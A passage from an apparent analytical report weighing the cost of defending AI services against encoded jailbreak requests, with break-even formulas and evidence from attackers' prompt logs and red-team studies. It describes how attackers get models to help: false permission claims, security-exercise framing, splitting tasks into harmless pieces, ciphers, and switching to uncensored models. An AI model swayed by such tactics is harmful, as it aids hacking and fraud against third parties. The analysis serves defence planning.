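| Base case, older guards | $490,000 | $2,680,000 | Patching |
| Base case, newer guards | $490,000 | $150,000 | General defence |
| Harm of $100,000 a day, older guards | $3,640,000 | $2,680,000 | General defence |
| Two new encodings a year, newer guards | $98,000 | $150,000 | Patching |
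| General defence misses 90%, newer guards | $70,000 | $150,000 | Patching |

The first two rows differ only in the cost of the guards, and that is enough to reverse the choice. The speed of patching matters too. Solving the inequality for T gives the break-even time,

T = [s / ((1 − m) × n) − p] / h.

With the older guards and the other base-case figures, patching is cheaper if it takes less than about 36 days. With the newer guards, the limit is about three and a half hours.

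The model's estimate of the burden of a general defence is probably too high, because Anthropic's guards also stop harmful requests in plain English. A company that already runs them for that reason gets whatever protection they give against encodings with little added burden. However, the refusal rates come from ordinary traffic, so the burden might be higher for a service for programmers, who send more encoded text.

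Patches can also block more harmless traffic as they accumulate. If each one permanently blocks another 0.01 per cent, ten of them block 0.1 per cent, twice the rate of the newer guards. An exact decoder avoids most of these false positives, which is another reason to prefer one where possible.

The term hT assumes that harm builds up steadily. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply could directly cause great damage, since the damage may come before the patch. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many conversations or a long exchange with the model, because the operator has time to react.

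### What attackers' prompt logs show

The value of n depends on how often real attackers use encodings. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's security research group, Talos, in August 2026, analysed prompt histories from people who used AI tools for hacking and fraud. It found no sophisticated encoding. Most attackers got help simply by claiming to have permission. Others described the work as a security exercise, or divided it into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

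A defence against encodings would not have blocked any of these requests. In one case a model refused, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. In the cost model, h should therefore include only harm that the attacker could not have done as easily with another model.

Cisco Talos gives no rate of encoded requests, and the word "sophisticated" does not rule out that a few people used something as simple as Base64. Even finding no encoded requests in a small group would be weak evidence that attackers rarely use encodings. If none of 30 independent attackers used them, the true share who do could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

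The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers accidentally exposed the material online, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. Much of it came from coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and it concerns cybercrime, where models have to help with a lot of legitimate work that looks similar. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would face stricter safeguards and might have more reason to hide the request.

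Expert testers often use ciphers. Zhu and colleagues assembled 28 attacks, most of them from experienced testers of deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers to disguise requests and replies. The researchers chose the attacks for variety, so these figures don't show how often testers use ciphers either. But the contrast with the Talos logs makes sense if people turn to encodings mainly when plain requests fail. In that case, better defences against plain requests could increase n. An operator would then have to keep checking its own stored conversations for encoded requests instead of relying on logs from when attackers did not need encodings.
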